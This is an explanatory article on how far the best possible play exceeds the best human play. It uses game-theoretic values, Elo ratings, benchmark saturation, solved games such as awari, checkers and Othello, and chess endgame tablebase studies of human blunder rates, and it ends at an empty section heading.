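# Measuring how much headroom exists above human performance

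## What headroom above human performance means

Headroom above human performance is the gap between the best human performance at a task and the ceiling, which is the best performance that the task's rules, mathematics or physics allow. It matters for forecasting artificial intelligence (AI) because it limits how far a more capable system can surpass humans. No machine can do better at a game that people already play without error, but where the best humans are far below the ceiling, a machine may surpass them by a wide margin and keep improving.

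Headroom is different from the margin, which is how far a given AI system stands above the best humans, wherever the ceiling is. Suppose a courier company must send one van to forty addresses, and the shortest possible route is 100 kilometres. The best human planner finds a route of 150 kilometres and a program finds one of 130. The headroom is 50 kilometres and the program's margin is 20, so the program beats every person, but its route is still 30 kilometres longer than necessary. In another town, the shortest route is also 100 kilometres, but the best planner finds one of 102 and the program finds one of 100. The margin there is only 2 kilometres, and no future program will widen it because the route is already as short as possible.

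*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) calls the human threshold a moving target because people improve as their tools and teaching improve. At the extreme, people could match any machine by first building it. The paper therefore defines superintelligence against a fixed group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. Chess records use a much narrower standard, one unaided player against a clock. Headroom above a single person is usually larger than headroom above a big team with software.

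Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), takes as a core assumption that no "human ceiling" limits AI. It assumes this partly because machines have already passed people at several clearly defined tasks, and because it finds no principled argument that progress should stop once AI matches the most capable humans. This suggests that ceilings lie above human level, at least for many tasks, but not how far above.

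General theory does not settle that either. Genewein and colleagues list limits that would bind any intelligence, including the speed of light, the energy needed to erase information, the incompleteness of measurements and the difficulty of certain computations. They concede that such limits rarely show whether a particular feat, such as "curing" ageing, is possible. Limits on computation, for instance, often concern the worst case, and approximate methods often do well with far less computing than the worst case requires. An idealised agent called AIXI sets an exact ceiling for intelligence as a whole, because it earns the highest average reward over all computable tasks when simpler tasks count for more. But no computer can run AIXI exactly, and a specialist may beat it at any single task. Researchers therefore have to study one task at a time to get a meaningful figure.

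### Game-theoretic value, perfect play and blunders

Board games are the easiest place to start, because their rules determine the best possible result. In a two-player game with no dice or hidden cards, every position has a game-theoretic value, which is the result (win, draw or loss) that follows when both sides play without error. Working backward from the end of the game gives this value.

Suppose White can choose move A, B or C, Black then picks one of two replies, and the game is over.

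| White's move | If Black picks reply 1 | If Black picks reply 2 | Value of White's move |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | White wins | Draw | Draw |
| B | White wins | Black wins | Black wins |
| C | Draw | Draw | Draw |

If White plays A, Black can lose or draw and chooses the draw. If White plays B, Black can win and does. If White plays C, the game is a draw whatever Black does. White's best result is therefore a draw, and that is the value of the position. If, one move earlier, Black had to choose between this position and one where Black loses at once, Black would choose this one, so the earlier position is also a draw. Longer games can be solved by repeating the same reasoning.

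Perfect play is play that never worsens the value of the position. A and C both qualify. A blunder is a move that worsens the value for the player who makes it. B is a blunder because it turns a draw into a loss, and Black would also blunder by answering A with reply 1. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) used this definition to study human errors in chess. Under this definition, every position offers at least one move that keeps its value. A player whose position is already lost cannot blunder, because the value cannot get worse, so the study left such positions out of its counts.

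The definition is coarse because it treats A and C as equals, though only A gives Black a chance to make a mistake. Against an opponent who might make one, A is the better practical choice. "Optimal" can therefore mean either perfect play or the play that scores most against a particular opponent, and the two may differ.

*Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) applies the backward argument to chess. Every chess position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw, and a machine could in principle find out which by following every line of play to its end. Two players with unlimited intellect would know the result before the first move. Shannon estimated that there are about 10^120 lines from the opening position, so a machine that checked one every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years. Chess thus has a definite ceiling on performance, but nobody can compute it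 this way.

Some games have a shortcut to perfect play. In Nim, players take turns removing matches from piles, and whoever takes the last match wins. The shortcut is to write the pile sizes in binary, one under another, and count the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player to move loses against perfect play; otherwise that player can win. Piles of 1, 2 and 3 become 01, 10 and 11, with two ones in each column, so the player to move is in a losing position. Anyone who learns this rule plays perfectly, so for them the headroom in Nim is zero.

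Chess engines also work backward, but only from a few moves ahead, using estimates instead of true results. In Shannon's illustration, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. Black's best replies leave White with estimated scores of +1, −7 and −6, so the machine plays the move worth +1, which may be a mistake if the estimates are wrong.

For this reason, the word "blunder" needs care. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) defines a blunder as a move that cuts the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points, based on the Stockfish engine's evaluation. A move that cuts the chance from 95% to 80% meets this definition, but it is not a blunder in the exact sense if the position is still a forced win. Counting such blunders measures distance from the engine, which reflects distance from the ceiling only to the extent that the engine is right.

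### Elo ratings and expected scores

Values describe positions. To compare players, chess uses the Elo rating, a number that Arpad Elo devised so that the difference between two players predicts their expected score, which is the average number of points per game with a win as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. If a player's rating is *d* points above the opponent's, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

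For equal players, *d* is 0 and the formula gives 0.5. For *d* = 200, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, and 1/1.316 is about 0.76. For *d* = 400, 10^(−1) is 0.1, and 1/1.1 is about 0.91. Each further 400 points multiplies the ratio of the two players' expected scores by ten.

An expected score counts a draw as half a win, so it is not the probability of winning. A score of 0.76 over 100 games could come from 76 wins and 24 losses, or from 52 wins and 48 draws, and the Elo formula does not separate the two cases. The formula's predictions are also only approximate. *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, by Berg, compared them with the results of some 2.1 million games between players rated 2000 or more. White scored about 0.04 points a game more than predicted, an edge worth roughly 35 rating points, because the formula does not account for who moves first. When ratings were far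 apart, the weaker player did somewhat better than predicted in human games but worse in engine games. The same rating gap may therefore correspond to slightly different average scores for people and for engines.

Ratings are relative to the pool of players who produced them. Only rating differences enter the prediction formula, so adding 500 points to everyone's rating would not change any prediction. In March 2024, the World Chess Federation, FIDE, raised the lower ratings on its list to correct for drift. A player rated 1000 moved to 1400 and one rated 1500 moved to 1700, with no change in how well they played.

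The scale also has no built-in maximum. The expected score approaches 1 as *d* grows but never reaches it, so a player who won every game would have no finite rating. A perfect chess player might still have a finite rating, because even a perfect player cannot force a win from a drawn position if the opponent makes no mistake.

Chess engines outperform the best humans by a large margin, but the total headroom above human play is unknown. *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024), a set of University at Buffalo lecture notes, reports that only 13 people have ever reached a FIDE rating of 2800, while engines exceed 3600. It counts eleven 200-point classes from an adult beginner to the world champion, and four more from the champion to the engines. Under the rating formula, an 800-point lead gives an expected score of 0.99. That figure is rough, since engines earn their ratings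 mostly against other engines, in a different pool. It also doesn't measure how far the engines are from perfect play.

### Test ceilings and skill ceilings

Many other skills are usually measured with a fixed set of questions, which AI researchers call a benchmark. A ten-year-old who knows the multiplication tables and a professional mathematician will both score 100% on a multiplication test, so the test shows no difference between them. Their scores show only that no question was hard enough to trip up either of them. A perfect score marks the ceiling of the skill, and not just of the test, only if the test covers everything the skill involves.

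AI benchmarks often reach this state. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 of them and found 29 saturated, meaning that the scores no longer reliably separate the best models. Its index runs from 0 to 1 and compares the gap between the top model and the fifth-best with the gap that chance alone might produce. If those two models score 95% and 93% on a test of 1,000 questions, the index is 0.89, or high saturation. That result depends on using the square root of the number of questions as the effective size of the test, which the paper does to stop very large tests from dominating. With the full 1,000, the same scores give 0.03, or low saturation. When the researchers compared the two settings, the ranking of benchmarks barely changed but only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same category, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the count of 29.

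A test is not necessarily saturated when models reach human level, since two models may both outscore people and still be far enough apart for the test to rank them. Top models may also bunch together well below full marks, a pattern Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation, until a new kind of model pulls ahead. Scores can therefore plateau because of the test or the current generation of models, even when the skill is far from its ceiling.

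Models with equal scores can differ in skill. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) set aside the questions that the three strongest models of one half-year had all answered correctly, and used the remaining, harder questions to measure the ability of 16 newer models. It then tested whether that ability could be predicted from the newer models' correct answers to the easy questions alone. Scores could not help, because every answer in the sample was correct. But when a language model compared the written solutions in pairs, the squared prediction error was about a fifth of the error from assigning every model the average ability of its predecessors. In mathematics and science, the method failed to beat that average in four of the ten periods tested, and it underestimated the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It also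 depends on older models whose ability on harder questions is already on record, so it can rank models above a test's ceiling but cannot show how high the skill could go.

Human graders can also limit how much skill a test can measure. In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, Manheim imagines someone in 1970 who plans to evaluate chess programs by asking grandmasters to grade their moves. The plan works for decades but breaks down in the late 1990s, when the moves grandmasters approve of are no longer reliably the ones that win. Chess programs can instead be tested by playing one another, but medicine has no equivalent contest. If doctors grade a program that spots a cancer none of them can see, they will mark it wrong, and the score will stay wrong unless someone checks what happened to the patient a year later.

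### Kinds of evidence about ceilings

An estimate of a ceiling can come up from below, from what existing players and programs do, or down from above, from theory. Estimates from below can miss abilities unlike any seen so far, while a theoretical limit may sit higher than anything achievable. Researchers have used six kinds of evidence:

- Exact solutions give the ceiling outright, because a computer has worked out the value of the opening position, or of every position, as in the board games awari, checkers and Othello.
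- Statistical extrapolation takes a trend, such as the rising share of draws among stronger chess players, and extends it to the point where errors would vanish.
- Handicaps measure the gap between two players by the head start that makes their games even.
- Losses to a best response, an opponent designed to score as much as possible against one particular strategy, show how far that strategy is from unbeatable, which is the usual yardstick in poker.
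- Proved bounds are theorems stating that no solution, by a human or a machine, can do better than a certain limit.
- Unpredictable noise caps the score of any forecaster, since chance decides part of the outcome.

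## Awari, checkers and Othello measured against exact solutions

An exact solution fixes the ceiling of a game, but how much it reveals about the players depends on how completely researchers have solved the game. They distinguish three levels:

- An ultra-weak solution gives only the value of the opening position. In the board game Hex, for example, the first player can always win, but on large boards nobody knows how.
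- A weak solution also gives a strategy that secures this value from the opening position, whatever the opponent does.
- A strong solution gives the value of every position that legal play can reach.

A weak solution takes far less computing than a strong one. To show that White can at least draw, a program needs only one good move for White in each position, plus every reply that Black could make. *Semi-Strongly Solved* (Takizawa, 2026) compares the two searches for an idealised game that offers *b* moves in every position and lasts *d* moves. A search of the whole game visits about *b*^*d* positions, but a weak solution needs only about *b*^(*d*/2) if the program always tries the best move first. If *b* is 10 and *d* is 20, that is 10^10 positions instead of 10^20.

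The shortcuts that make a weak solution easier to compute also make it poorly suited to grading moves. Grading a move requires the value of the position before it and the value after it. A weak solution omits most of the positions that arise only after a mistake, and for many others it gives only a bound, such as "at least a draw". Only a strong solution can grade every move two fallible players make, because it covers every position they can reach.

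| Game | Positions | Most complete solution | Value of the opening position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awari | 889 billion | Strong (2002) | Draw |
| Connect Four | 4.5 trillion | Strong (2025) | First player wins |
| Checkers | 5 × 10^20 | Weak (2007) | Draw |
| Othello | about 10^28 | Weak (2023) | Draw |

### Awari

Awari is an African game for two players, played on two rows of six pits that each start with four stones. On each turn, a player picks up all the stones from one pit and drops them one at a time into the pits that follow. If the last stone brings an opponent's pit to two or three stones, the player captures those stones and sometimes the ones in the pits just before it. Whoever captures more than 24 of the 48 stones wins.

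Awari is a draw with perfect play. Romein and Bal (2002) showed this in *Awari Is Solved* by building a separate database for each number of stones, from nearly empty boards up to the 48 stones of the opening. Captures only remove stones, so a position's outcome depends only on positions with the same number of stones or fewer, and each database could draw on the smaller ones. Earlier researchers had built databases for up to 40 stones and searched forward from the opening, but the search did not reach the databases quickly enough. Romein and Bal's computation took 51 hours on a cluster of 144 processors.

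The database gives the final number of stones as well as the winner, so it can measure how many stones each mistake loses. Romein and Bal used it to reanalyse eight games that two programs, Marvin and Softwari, played at the 2000 Computer Olympiad in London. People had expected both programs to play almost perfectly, so even before this analysis it was a surprise that three of the eight games had a winner. Both programs had databases covering every position with 34 stones or fewer, so the games stopped there and the test covered only the earlier play. Marvin played a correct move 82% of the time and Softwari 87%. Some mistakes came as early as the third move, while the programs were still following their prepared openings.

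A move counts as wrong if another move would have led to more captured stones, even when the player still wins. In the last game Marvin made 13 wrong moves and won anyway. Romein and Bal's scores for each move show that only three of the 13 were blunders that turned a winning position into a drawn one. The other ten lost stones without changing the result.

The share of correct moves also doesn't measure how many stones the mistakes lost. Softwari made fewer mistakes than Marvin but lost almost as many stones per move, 0.25 against 0.27, because its average mistake lost about 1.9 stones and Marvin's about 1.5. Both programs found the right move more than four times in five, yet they would usually lose to a perfect opponent. Romein and Bal estimated that, at this rate, either program would lose to the database by about 27 to 21, three stones short of an even split.

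The eight games also show that a draw is weak evidence of perfect play. Five of them were drawn, but only two of those contained no mistakes. In the other three, at least one program reached a winning position but failed to win.

Romein and Bal's *Solving the Game of Awari using Parallel Retrograde Analysis* (2003) showed that expert opening theory was partly wrong. Experts believed that only one reply to a popular first move avoided defeat, but two other replies also draw, and some openings they had considered draws are losses. Romein and Bal also put their score database online as an opponent and set it to make small mistakes by default, because otherwise no human could ever beat it. They did not grade any human games, but the database became a public dataset in 2024, so anyone with records of human games could now grade them move by move.

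### Checkers and Marion Tinsley

Checkers, or draughts on an 8×8 board, has too many positions for a complete database. Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007), in *Checkers Is Solved*, therefore searched both forward from the start of the game and backward from its end. The backward search resembled the one for awari, with pieces in place of stones, and produced the exact value of all 39 trillion positions with ten pieces or fewer. Building the databases for up to eight pieces took from 1989 to 1996. In 2001, faster computers repeated that work in a month, and the ten-piece database was finished in 2005.

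The forward search started from the opening position. A program called the manager tracked the unfinished proof and chose which positions to examine next. Other programs, called solvers, searched ahead from those positions until their lines reached the database. The search was easier because checkers players must capture whenever they can, which soon brings the board down to ten pieces.

When a solver could not find an exact value, it returned an estimate. The manager provisionally treated large advantages as wins and large disadvantages as losses, and completed an outline of the proof on that basis. It then raised the threshold for what counted as large and repeated the process until the proof no longer relied on estimates. The forward search examined roughly 10^14 of the game's 5 × 10^20 positions and established that checkers is a draw.

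The proof's opening moves show why it cannot grade players. If Black, who moves first in checkers, plays 09-13 (the numbers stand for squares), White can draw by replying 22-17. For each of White's six other replies, the proof contains an answer that gives Black at least a draw. That proves White has nothing better than 22-17, so the programs did not need to check whether Black also had a winning answer. The proof therefore does not settle whether a reply such as 21-17 draws or loses.

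The gap is wider in tournament play because organisers choose the first three moves at random. The proof uses 19 of these openings. It shows that seven are draws and one is a loss for Black. For the other eleven, it shows only that Black cannot win, so Black may already be in a lost position before the players make their first choice.

Marion Tinsley, a mathematics professor who dominated checkers from the 1950s until the 1990s, is the most important human player to grade against exact solutions. Schaeffer (1996), in *Marion Tinsley*, counts seven losses over thousands of games in the last 45 years of Tinsley's life and calls this "as close to perfection as is humanly possible". The University of Alberta, where Schaeffer's team built the checkers program Chinook, credits Tinsley with "perfect logic and an infallible memory". Few champions in any game have lost so rarely, though counts of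 his losses differ. The 1996 tally implies five before Tinsley's 1992 match with Chinook, while Schaeffer and colleagues give three for 1950 to 1991.

A record of losses depends on the opponents, however. Most people played Tinsley for a draw and did not dare to try for a win, so they took few risks that might have exposed a weakness. Chinook did take risks. The two played three matches:

| Year | Tinsley's wins | Chinook's wins | Draws |
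|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 1 | 0 | 13 |
| 1992 | 4 | 2 | 33 |
| 1994 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Tinsley withdrew from the 1994 match because of ill health, which gave Chinook the title. He died of cancer the following April, so nobody learned whether Chinook had become the stronger player.

Tinsley lost about one game in twenty to Chinook in 1992, many times his rate against people, although two losses are too few to give a precise figure. If a perfect player beat him that often and drew the rest, his expected score would be about 0.47. The best possible score against a perfect player is 0.5, so the headroom would be about 0.03 points per game. The true figure could be larger, because Chinook was far from perfect in 1992. Three of its four losses came from opening mistakes, and the fourth was a forfeit in a drawn position. A perfect opponent that also chose the drawing lines hardest to play against might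 have won more often.

Chinook could not have graded Tinsley reliably, because when an engine disagreed with a player that strong, the engine could have been wrong. In one of the 1990 games, Tinsley told Schaeffer that the program would regret the move it had just made. Chinook was searching twenty moves ahead and rated its own position as better, but it lost. Tinsley wrote in his notes that the outcome was clear one move later, and Schaeffer estimated that Chinook would have had to look sixty moves ahead to see it.

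The weak solution shows that nobody, including Tinsley, can beat a player who follows it. It doesn't show how many of Tinsley's draws were free of blunders. Some probably contained blunders, because Schaeffer reports that Tinsley in old age often took a draw from a winning position to save effort. That is a blunder under the exact definition, though it reveals little about his ability.

The ten-piece database is a strong solution of the positions it covers, so researchers could use it to grade the final stage of every game Tinsley played. Smaller databases had already revealed misjudgments by leading players. At the 1994 US championship, Tinsley was trying to win an ending against the grandmaster Elbert Lowder when officials consulted Chinook's database, which listed the position as a draw. The grandmaster Don Lafferty, whom Chinook's developers rated second only to Tinsley, once entered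 an ending against Chinook believing it was drawn, but the database listed it as a win for the program.

### Othello

In Othello, players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board, and each move flips the opposing discs trapped in a line between the new disc and another of the same colour. The player with more discs at the end wins. In *Othello Is Solved*, Takizawa (2023) used an existing engine, Edax, to prove that the game is a draw with perfect play.

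Takizawa listed the 2,958,551 positions that can arise with 50 empty squares, ten moves into the game, and ran Edax on each for ten seconds to predict its value. An algorithm then picked 2,587 of these positions so that the opening position must be a draw if all their predicted values were correct. To check the predictions, Takizawa searched from each position to boards with 36 empty squares, which Edax could solve exactly. When an exact value contradicted an estimate, the program corrected the estimate and worked out which further positions it needed to solve. Edax solved about 1.5 billion positions in total, and all 2,587 predictions proved correct. Computational Complexity's blog post *Othello. Solved* (2023) describes a program from the 1980s, co-written by the blogger, that could play Othello perfectly from 14 moves before the end.

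The proof depends on Edax being exact in those last 36 squares. Strong engines normally save time by skipping moves that look bad, which is not valid in a proof. Takizawa had reported turning off aspiration search, which narrows the range of scores that the engine considers. In *Othello is solved (weakly)* (2023), a computer chess forum thread started by the user ernest, John Kominek doubted that this removed every shortcut.

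Richard Delorme, who wrote Edax, answered that aspiration search does not skip moves because they look bad. Other features do, but the standard version of Edax already switches them off when it solves a position to the end. Delorme then read Takizawa's modified code and approved it. The modification changed the shallow preliminary searches, which help Edax decide which moves to try first, but did not change the final exact search. Delorme had also tested Edax on thousands of positions from recorded games.

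This answers Kominek's objection, although Delorme checked the code and did not rerun the 1.5 billion solutions, so a hardware fault could in principle have corrupted some of them. Takizawa had already addressed this risk, noting that most of the calculations ran on machines with error-correcting memory and that anyone can recompute a suspect result with the published software. A single wrong value would also be very unlikely to change the final result of a draw. Schaeffer and colleagues made the same argument about checkers, where an error 40 moves from the start would change the result only if its effect carried through every choice back to the opening.

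Like the proof for checkers, Takizawa's proof cannot be used to grade human games. The accompanying program never loses, but it may fail to take advantage of an opponent's blunders. Takizawa used a collection of 61,549 recorded games only to break ties in Edax's ratings when choosing which positions to prove.

The engine Edax correctly predicted the result of all 2,587 early positions in the proof, so its judgement of Othello openings appears to be very good. Its estimates were less reliable in unusual positions. Some positions that looked lopsided took a great deal of computing to solve, and Takizawa suspects that Edax systematically misjudges positions that rarely occur in real games.

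### Connect Four and semi-strong solutions

Connect Four is small enough for a strong solution. Players drop discs into an upright grid of seven columns and six rows, and the first to line up four wins. James Allen and Victor Allis independently showed in 1988 that the first player can force a win. In 2025 Markus Böck strongly solved the game on consumer hardware, producing a table of the value of each of its 4.5 trillion positions. The ceiling depends on who starts, because a perfect player wins every game when moving first but loses when moving second against another perfect player. The table records only wins, draws and losses, so a move that needlessly delays a win still counts as perfect.

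Researchers could use this table to grade every move in any human game of Connect Four, but the best-known grading of human moves against exact values comes from chess, where tablebases provide strong solutions for positions with few pieces.

Larger games may not need a full strong solution. In 2023, Takizawa proposed an intermediate level, the semi-strong solution, and defined it exactly in a 2026 paper. A semi-strong solution gives the exact value of every position that can arise when one player is an engine that always plays a particular best move and the other, who may be a human, can play anything. It covers games with the engine on either side. If several moves are equally good, a fixed rule decides which one the engine plays.

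A semi-strong solution is enough to grade every move a human makes against the engine, however many mistakes the human makes. It does not cover most games between two people, because once both players have made moves the engine would not, the game can reach positions that the solution omits. To measure headroom above human performance in a game with only a semi-strong solution, researchers would have to record people playing the engine rather than rely on old tournament games.

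Takizawa tested semi-strong solving on 6×6 Othello. The finished solution stores about 97 million positions, but computing it required examining about 43 billion, some 32 times as many as a weak solution needed. An attempt to list every reachable position passed 4.4 trillion and ran out of storage when 25 of the 36 squares were full. In Connect Four, a semi-strong solution involved about 9,000 times fewer positions than the strong one. That figure overstates the reduction to expect in an unsolved game, because Takizawa used the existing strong solution to choose which moves to examine first.

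### How reliable expert belief has been

Experts have judged the value of the opening position well. The draw in awari did not surprise Romein and Bal, and checkers grandmasters had predicted a draw for decades. Yamana's Japanese magazine article on Takizawa's proof, *「オセロが解けた」を白黒ハッキリさせようじゃないか* (2024), reports that Othello players already considered a draw almost certain. In Scientific American's *Computers Solve Checkers*, the computer scientist Jaap van den Herik gave the usual reason for expecting a draw in checkers, that many games between the very best players end in draws.

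Experts have been less reliable judges of how well anyone plays. In awari, supposedly near-perfect programs chose the wrong move between 13% and 18% of the time, and parts of accepted opening theory were wrong. Chinook's databases overturned long-held views about standard checkers endings. *Solving the Game of Checkers* (Schaeffer and Lake, 1996) recounts that when a program by Arthur Samuel beat a self-proclaimed checkers master in 1962, the result entered the historical record as the solution of the game. Checkers was not solved until 2007.

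Mistakes by equally strong players tend to cancel out. If a game is a draw with perfect play, two good players who each make a few mistakes will often draw it too, as Marvin and Softwari did in three of their eight games. Frequent draws between top players are therefore decent evidence about the value of the opening, but poor evidence that the players are accurate. Mistakes also go unnoticed if nobody is strong enough to punish them, so the best player in the world has few ways to discover a weakness. Both effects make top players look closer to perfect than they are.

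How much these mistakes matter depends on the game. The awari programs gave up about a quarter of a stone per move, which was enough to lose to a perfect opponent. In checkers, Tinsley's mistakes seldom lost him a game, even against Chinook, so the belief that he was nearly perfect may be close to the truth about his results, though it hasn't been tested for every move he made.

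## Chess endgames checked against tablebases

Programmers have solved chess positions with few pieces left, though not the whole game. A tablebase lists the game-theoretic value of every such position, so it can be used to grade any move made from one. Researchers have used tablebases to grade hundreds of millions of human moves and those of two leading engines, Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero.

### How programmers build a tablebase

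The piece count includes the two kings and any pawns, so the smallest tables cover three pieces, such as a king and queen against a king. Salant and Spenkuch (2022), in *Complexity and Choice*, describe how a program fills in such a table by working backward from checkmate:

1. The program lists every legal position with those pieces, once with each side to move.
2. It marks the positions in which the player to move is already in checkmate.
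3. It looks for positions from which at least one move leads to a lost position for the opponent. The player to move there wins.
4. It looks for positions from which every move leads to a won position for the opponent. The player to move there loses.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until it finds no new wins or losses. Every remaining position is a draw.

The program builds the four-piece tables next. As in awari, a capture leads to a smaller table that the program has already finished. Promotion turns a pawn into another piece without reducing the number of pieces, so the program has to finish the tables without pawns first, then those with one pawn, and so on.

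The finished table gives the value of every legal move. In one position that Salant and Spenkuch show, White has 23 legal moves, of which three keep a forced win, ten draw and ten lose.

Tablebases differ in whether they account for the 50-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. Some forced wins take longer than that. Ronald de Man's widely used Syzygy tables account for the rule, while some others ignore it. Anderson and colleagues judged that the choice makes almost no difference to their counts of human errors.

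### Coverage in 2026

Tablebases for up to seven pieces are complete. The first public seven-piece set, the Lomonosov tables of 2012, took up about 140 terabytes, according to ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview*. Bojun Guo and de Man later completed the first free set, which revoof announced on the chess site Lichess in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*. De Man's format cut the storage to less than a seventh of what the Lomonosov tables took up.

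There are about 3.8 × 10^16 legal positions with eight pieces, roughly 90 times as many as with seven. In February 2026, Lichess put part of the eight-piece set online, 63 tebibytes of tables that Marc Bourzutschky had computed. Lichess' *Op1* explains that these tables cover positions in which a white pawn and a black pawn face each other on the same file, so that neither can promote unless a capture happens first. Since a capture leads to a seven-piece position, Bourzutschky could skip the eight-piece tables that have no pawns or only one. The files hold 1.3% of all legal eight-piece positions but about half of those that players reach in real games, because a game starts with eight such pairs of pawns and at least one pair often survives.

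The full 8-piece set is much further off. By late May 2026, de Man had written a program that can generate it on ordinary hardware and had finished the first two tables, one of them for four knights against two rooks. In *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, de Man, writing as syzygy, estimated that all 2,520 tables would take up 1.5 to 2 petabytes and did not expect to see them before the end of 2030. Another programmer in the thread, Koistinen (2026), planned to generate the tables himself and offered to store the files, but de Man estimated that the computation would take "many decades" on a single machine.

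The newest tables also need checking. De Man's table for five knights against a queen has 459 fewer winning positions with White to move than Bourzutschky's, out of about 99.7 billion, and neither count is obviously correct. The studies of players and engines below use tables with six pieces or fewer, which several programmers have generated independently.

Some well-known games have already been checked against the new tables. In the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov, Black had only one drawing move at a critical point, and analysts needed about thirty years to establish this convincingly. Lichess also lists a 1976 game in which Tigran Petrosian and Viktor Korchnoi drew from a position that White could have won, though the win is hard to find even with an engine's help. In a 2001 game against Ruslan Ponomariov, Korchnoi reached a winning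 ending and won it, but only after several errors by both players.

### Human errors with six pieces or fewer

Famous games show that top players make mistakes in endings, but not how often. To measure the rate, Anderson and colleagues took about 200 million games between amateurs on the Free Internet Chess Server and about one million tournament games between the world's strongest players. They kept the positions with six pieces or fewer in which the player to move could blunder, which left 24.6 million positions from the amateurs and 880,000 from the top players. They then used a tablebase to check whether each player's move was a blunder.

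Some positions offer many more ways to blunder than others. Anderson and colleagues define a position's blunder potential, *b*, as the share of its legal moves that are blunders, which is also the chance that a player moving at random would blunder. In the position with 23 legal moves, 20 are blunders, so *b* is 20/23, or about 0.87.

Error rates rose with *b* so regularly that a simple model roughly reproduced them. Suppose that a player is *c* times as likely to choose any particular sound move as any particular blunder. The blunders then have a total weight of *b* and the sound moves a total weight of *c*(1 − *b*), so

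blunder rate = *b* / (*b* + *c*(1 − *b*)) = *b* / (*c* − (*c* − 1)*b*)

A player who moves at random has a *c* of 1, and *c* grows without limit as play approaches perfection. The best-fitting value was about 15 for the amateurs and about 100 for the top players. When half the available moves are blunders, the model's predicted blunder rate is 0.5 / (15 − 7), or about 6%, for amateurs and 0.5 / (100 − 49.5), or about 1%, for top players.

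| Blunder potential | Random moves | Amateurs (*c* = 15) | Top players (*c* = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 6% | 1% |
| 0.87 | 87% | 31% | 6% |

The best chess players are far more accurate than amateurs but still fall short of perfect play, even in the simplest positions. Small error rates also add up. If the chance of a blunder is the same in every position, a player with a 1% blunder rate has an 82% chance of getting through 20 positions without one, while a player with a 6% rate has a 29% chance.

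Different time limits may explain part of the gap between the two groups, because the study focused on amateur games with three minutes per player, while players in international tournaments usually have far longer. The model also treats all blunders alike, whether they turn a win into a draw or a loss.

### Difficulty, skill and time

Anderson and colleagues tested what best predicts a blunder. They collected 600,000 amateur moves, half of them blunders, and trained a program to identify the blunders using different kinds of information.

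| Information available to the program | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None (guessing) | 50% |
| Time left on the clock | 53% |
| Both players' ratings | 55% |
| Blunder potential | 73% |
| All measures of the position's difficulty | 75% |
| Difficulty, ratings and time together | 75% |

Difficulty predicted errors much better than skill did, and adding ratings to the difficulty measures did not improve the program's predictions. Among amateurs rated between 1200 and 1800, a 0.2 increase in blunder potential raised errors by more than an extra 600 rating points lowered them. Players rated 2700 erred more often in positions with a blunder potential of 0.9 than players rated 1200 did in positions with a blunder potential of 0.3.

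Skill still matters. An 1800 player almost always beats a 1200 player, because a small advantage on each move builds up over a game. For the 25 positions with the most blunders, taken one at a time, the player's rating alone predicted blunders with 62% accuracy. But a raw error rate depends on the difficulty of the positions as much as on the player's skill, so two players' rates are comparable only if they faced equally difficult positions.

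The blunder rate fell smoothly as ratings rose, but the curve flattened at high ratings. This flattening does not show how close the best players are to perfect play. The curve would flatten even if every extra 100 rating points removed the same proportion of the remaining errors, because each step would then remove fewer errors than the last.

In some common positions, stronger players erred more often than weaker ones. In Anderson and colleagues' examples, the player to move had a forced win and could do no worse than draw, so there was no strategic reason to give up the win. The pattern remained among moves with more thinking time. The researchers suggest that players may get worse at some problems before they get better, like children who learn the rule for the past tense and start saying "speaked". These positions come from the amateur games, so they don't show that grandmasters do worse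 than beginners.

Salant and Spenkuch graded about 227 million moves played by nearly a quarter of a million experienced Lichess users between 2013 and 2020. Every position had six pieces or fewer, and the player to move had a forced win. Players threw away the win about 6% of the time, compared with roughly 25% for random moves. Most of these mistakes turned the win into a draw, but about 1% of all moves turned it into a loss.

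In positions with the same mix of winning, drawing and losing moves and the same distances to checkmate, titled players' error rate was about 0.8 percentage points lower than untitled players', and grandmasters' was about 1.1 points lower. The grandmasters' advantage was only about a fifth of the average error rate of 6%. By contrast, the model of Anderson and colleagues implies that when half the moves are blunders, top players make about a sixth as many errors as amateurs.

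Time probably explains much of the difference. Most Lichess games are fast, and Salant and Spenkuch found that the gap between titled and untitled players widens when both have longer to think. Anderson and colleagues saw the same effect in their amateur games. With ten seconds left, blunder rates ranged from about 5% to 7.5% depending on rating, but as the clock approached zero they converged on about 11% at every rating. Players seem to need time to use their endgame skill, so measured headroom is larger in fast games than in slow ones.

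Untitled players did as well as titled ones when the quickest checkmate was fewer than about 30 single moves away (15 by each side), but worse when it was further away. Making a win two single moves longer reduced the chance that a player would choose the move leading to it by 10% to 24%. *Complexity and Satisficing* (Salant and Spenkuch, 2025), a later version of the study, reports an experiment confirming that complexity leads people to misjudge how good an option is.

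The error rate also depended on which wrong moves were available. Replacing one losing move with a drawing one raised it by 0.84 percentage points, presumably because a drawing move looks more like a winning move. Blunder potential doesn't reflect this difference because it counts both kinds of mistake equally. The number of legal moves made almost no difference once the mix of move types was controlled for.

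Opponents often failed to punish these errors. Players who threw away a forced win still won 31% of the time, compared with 74% for players who chose a winning move.

### Engine errors

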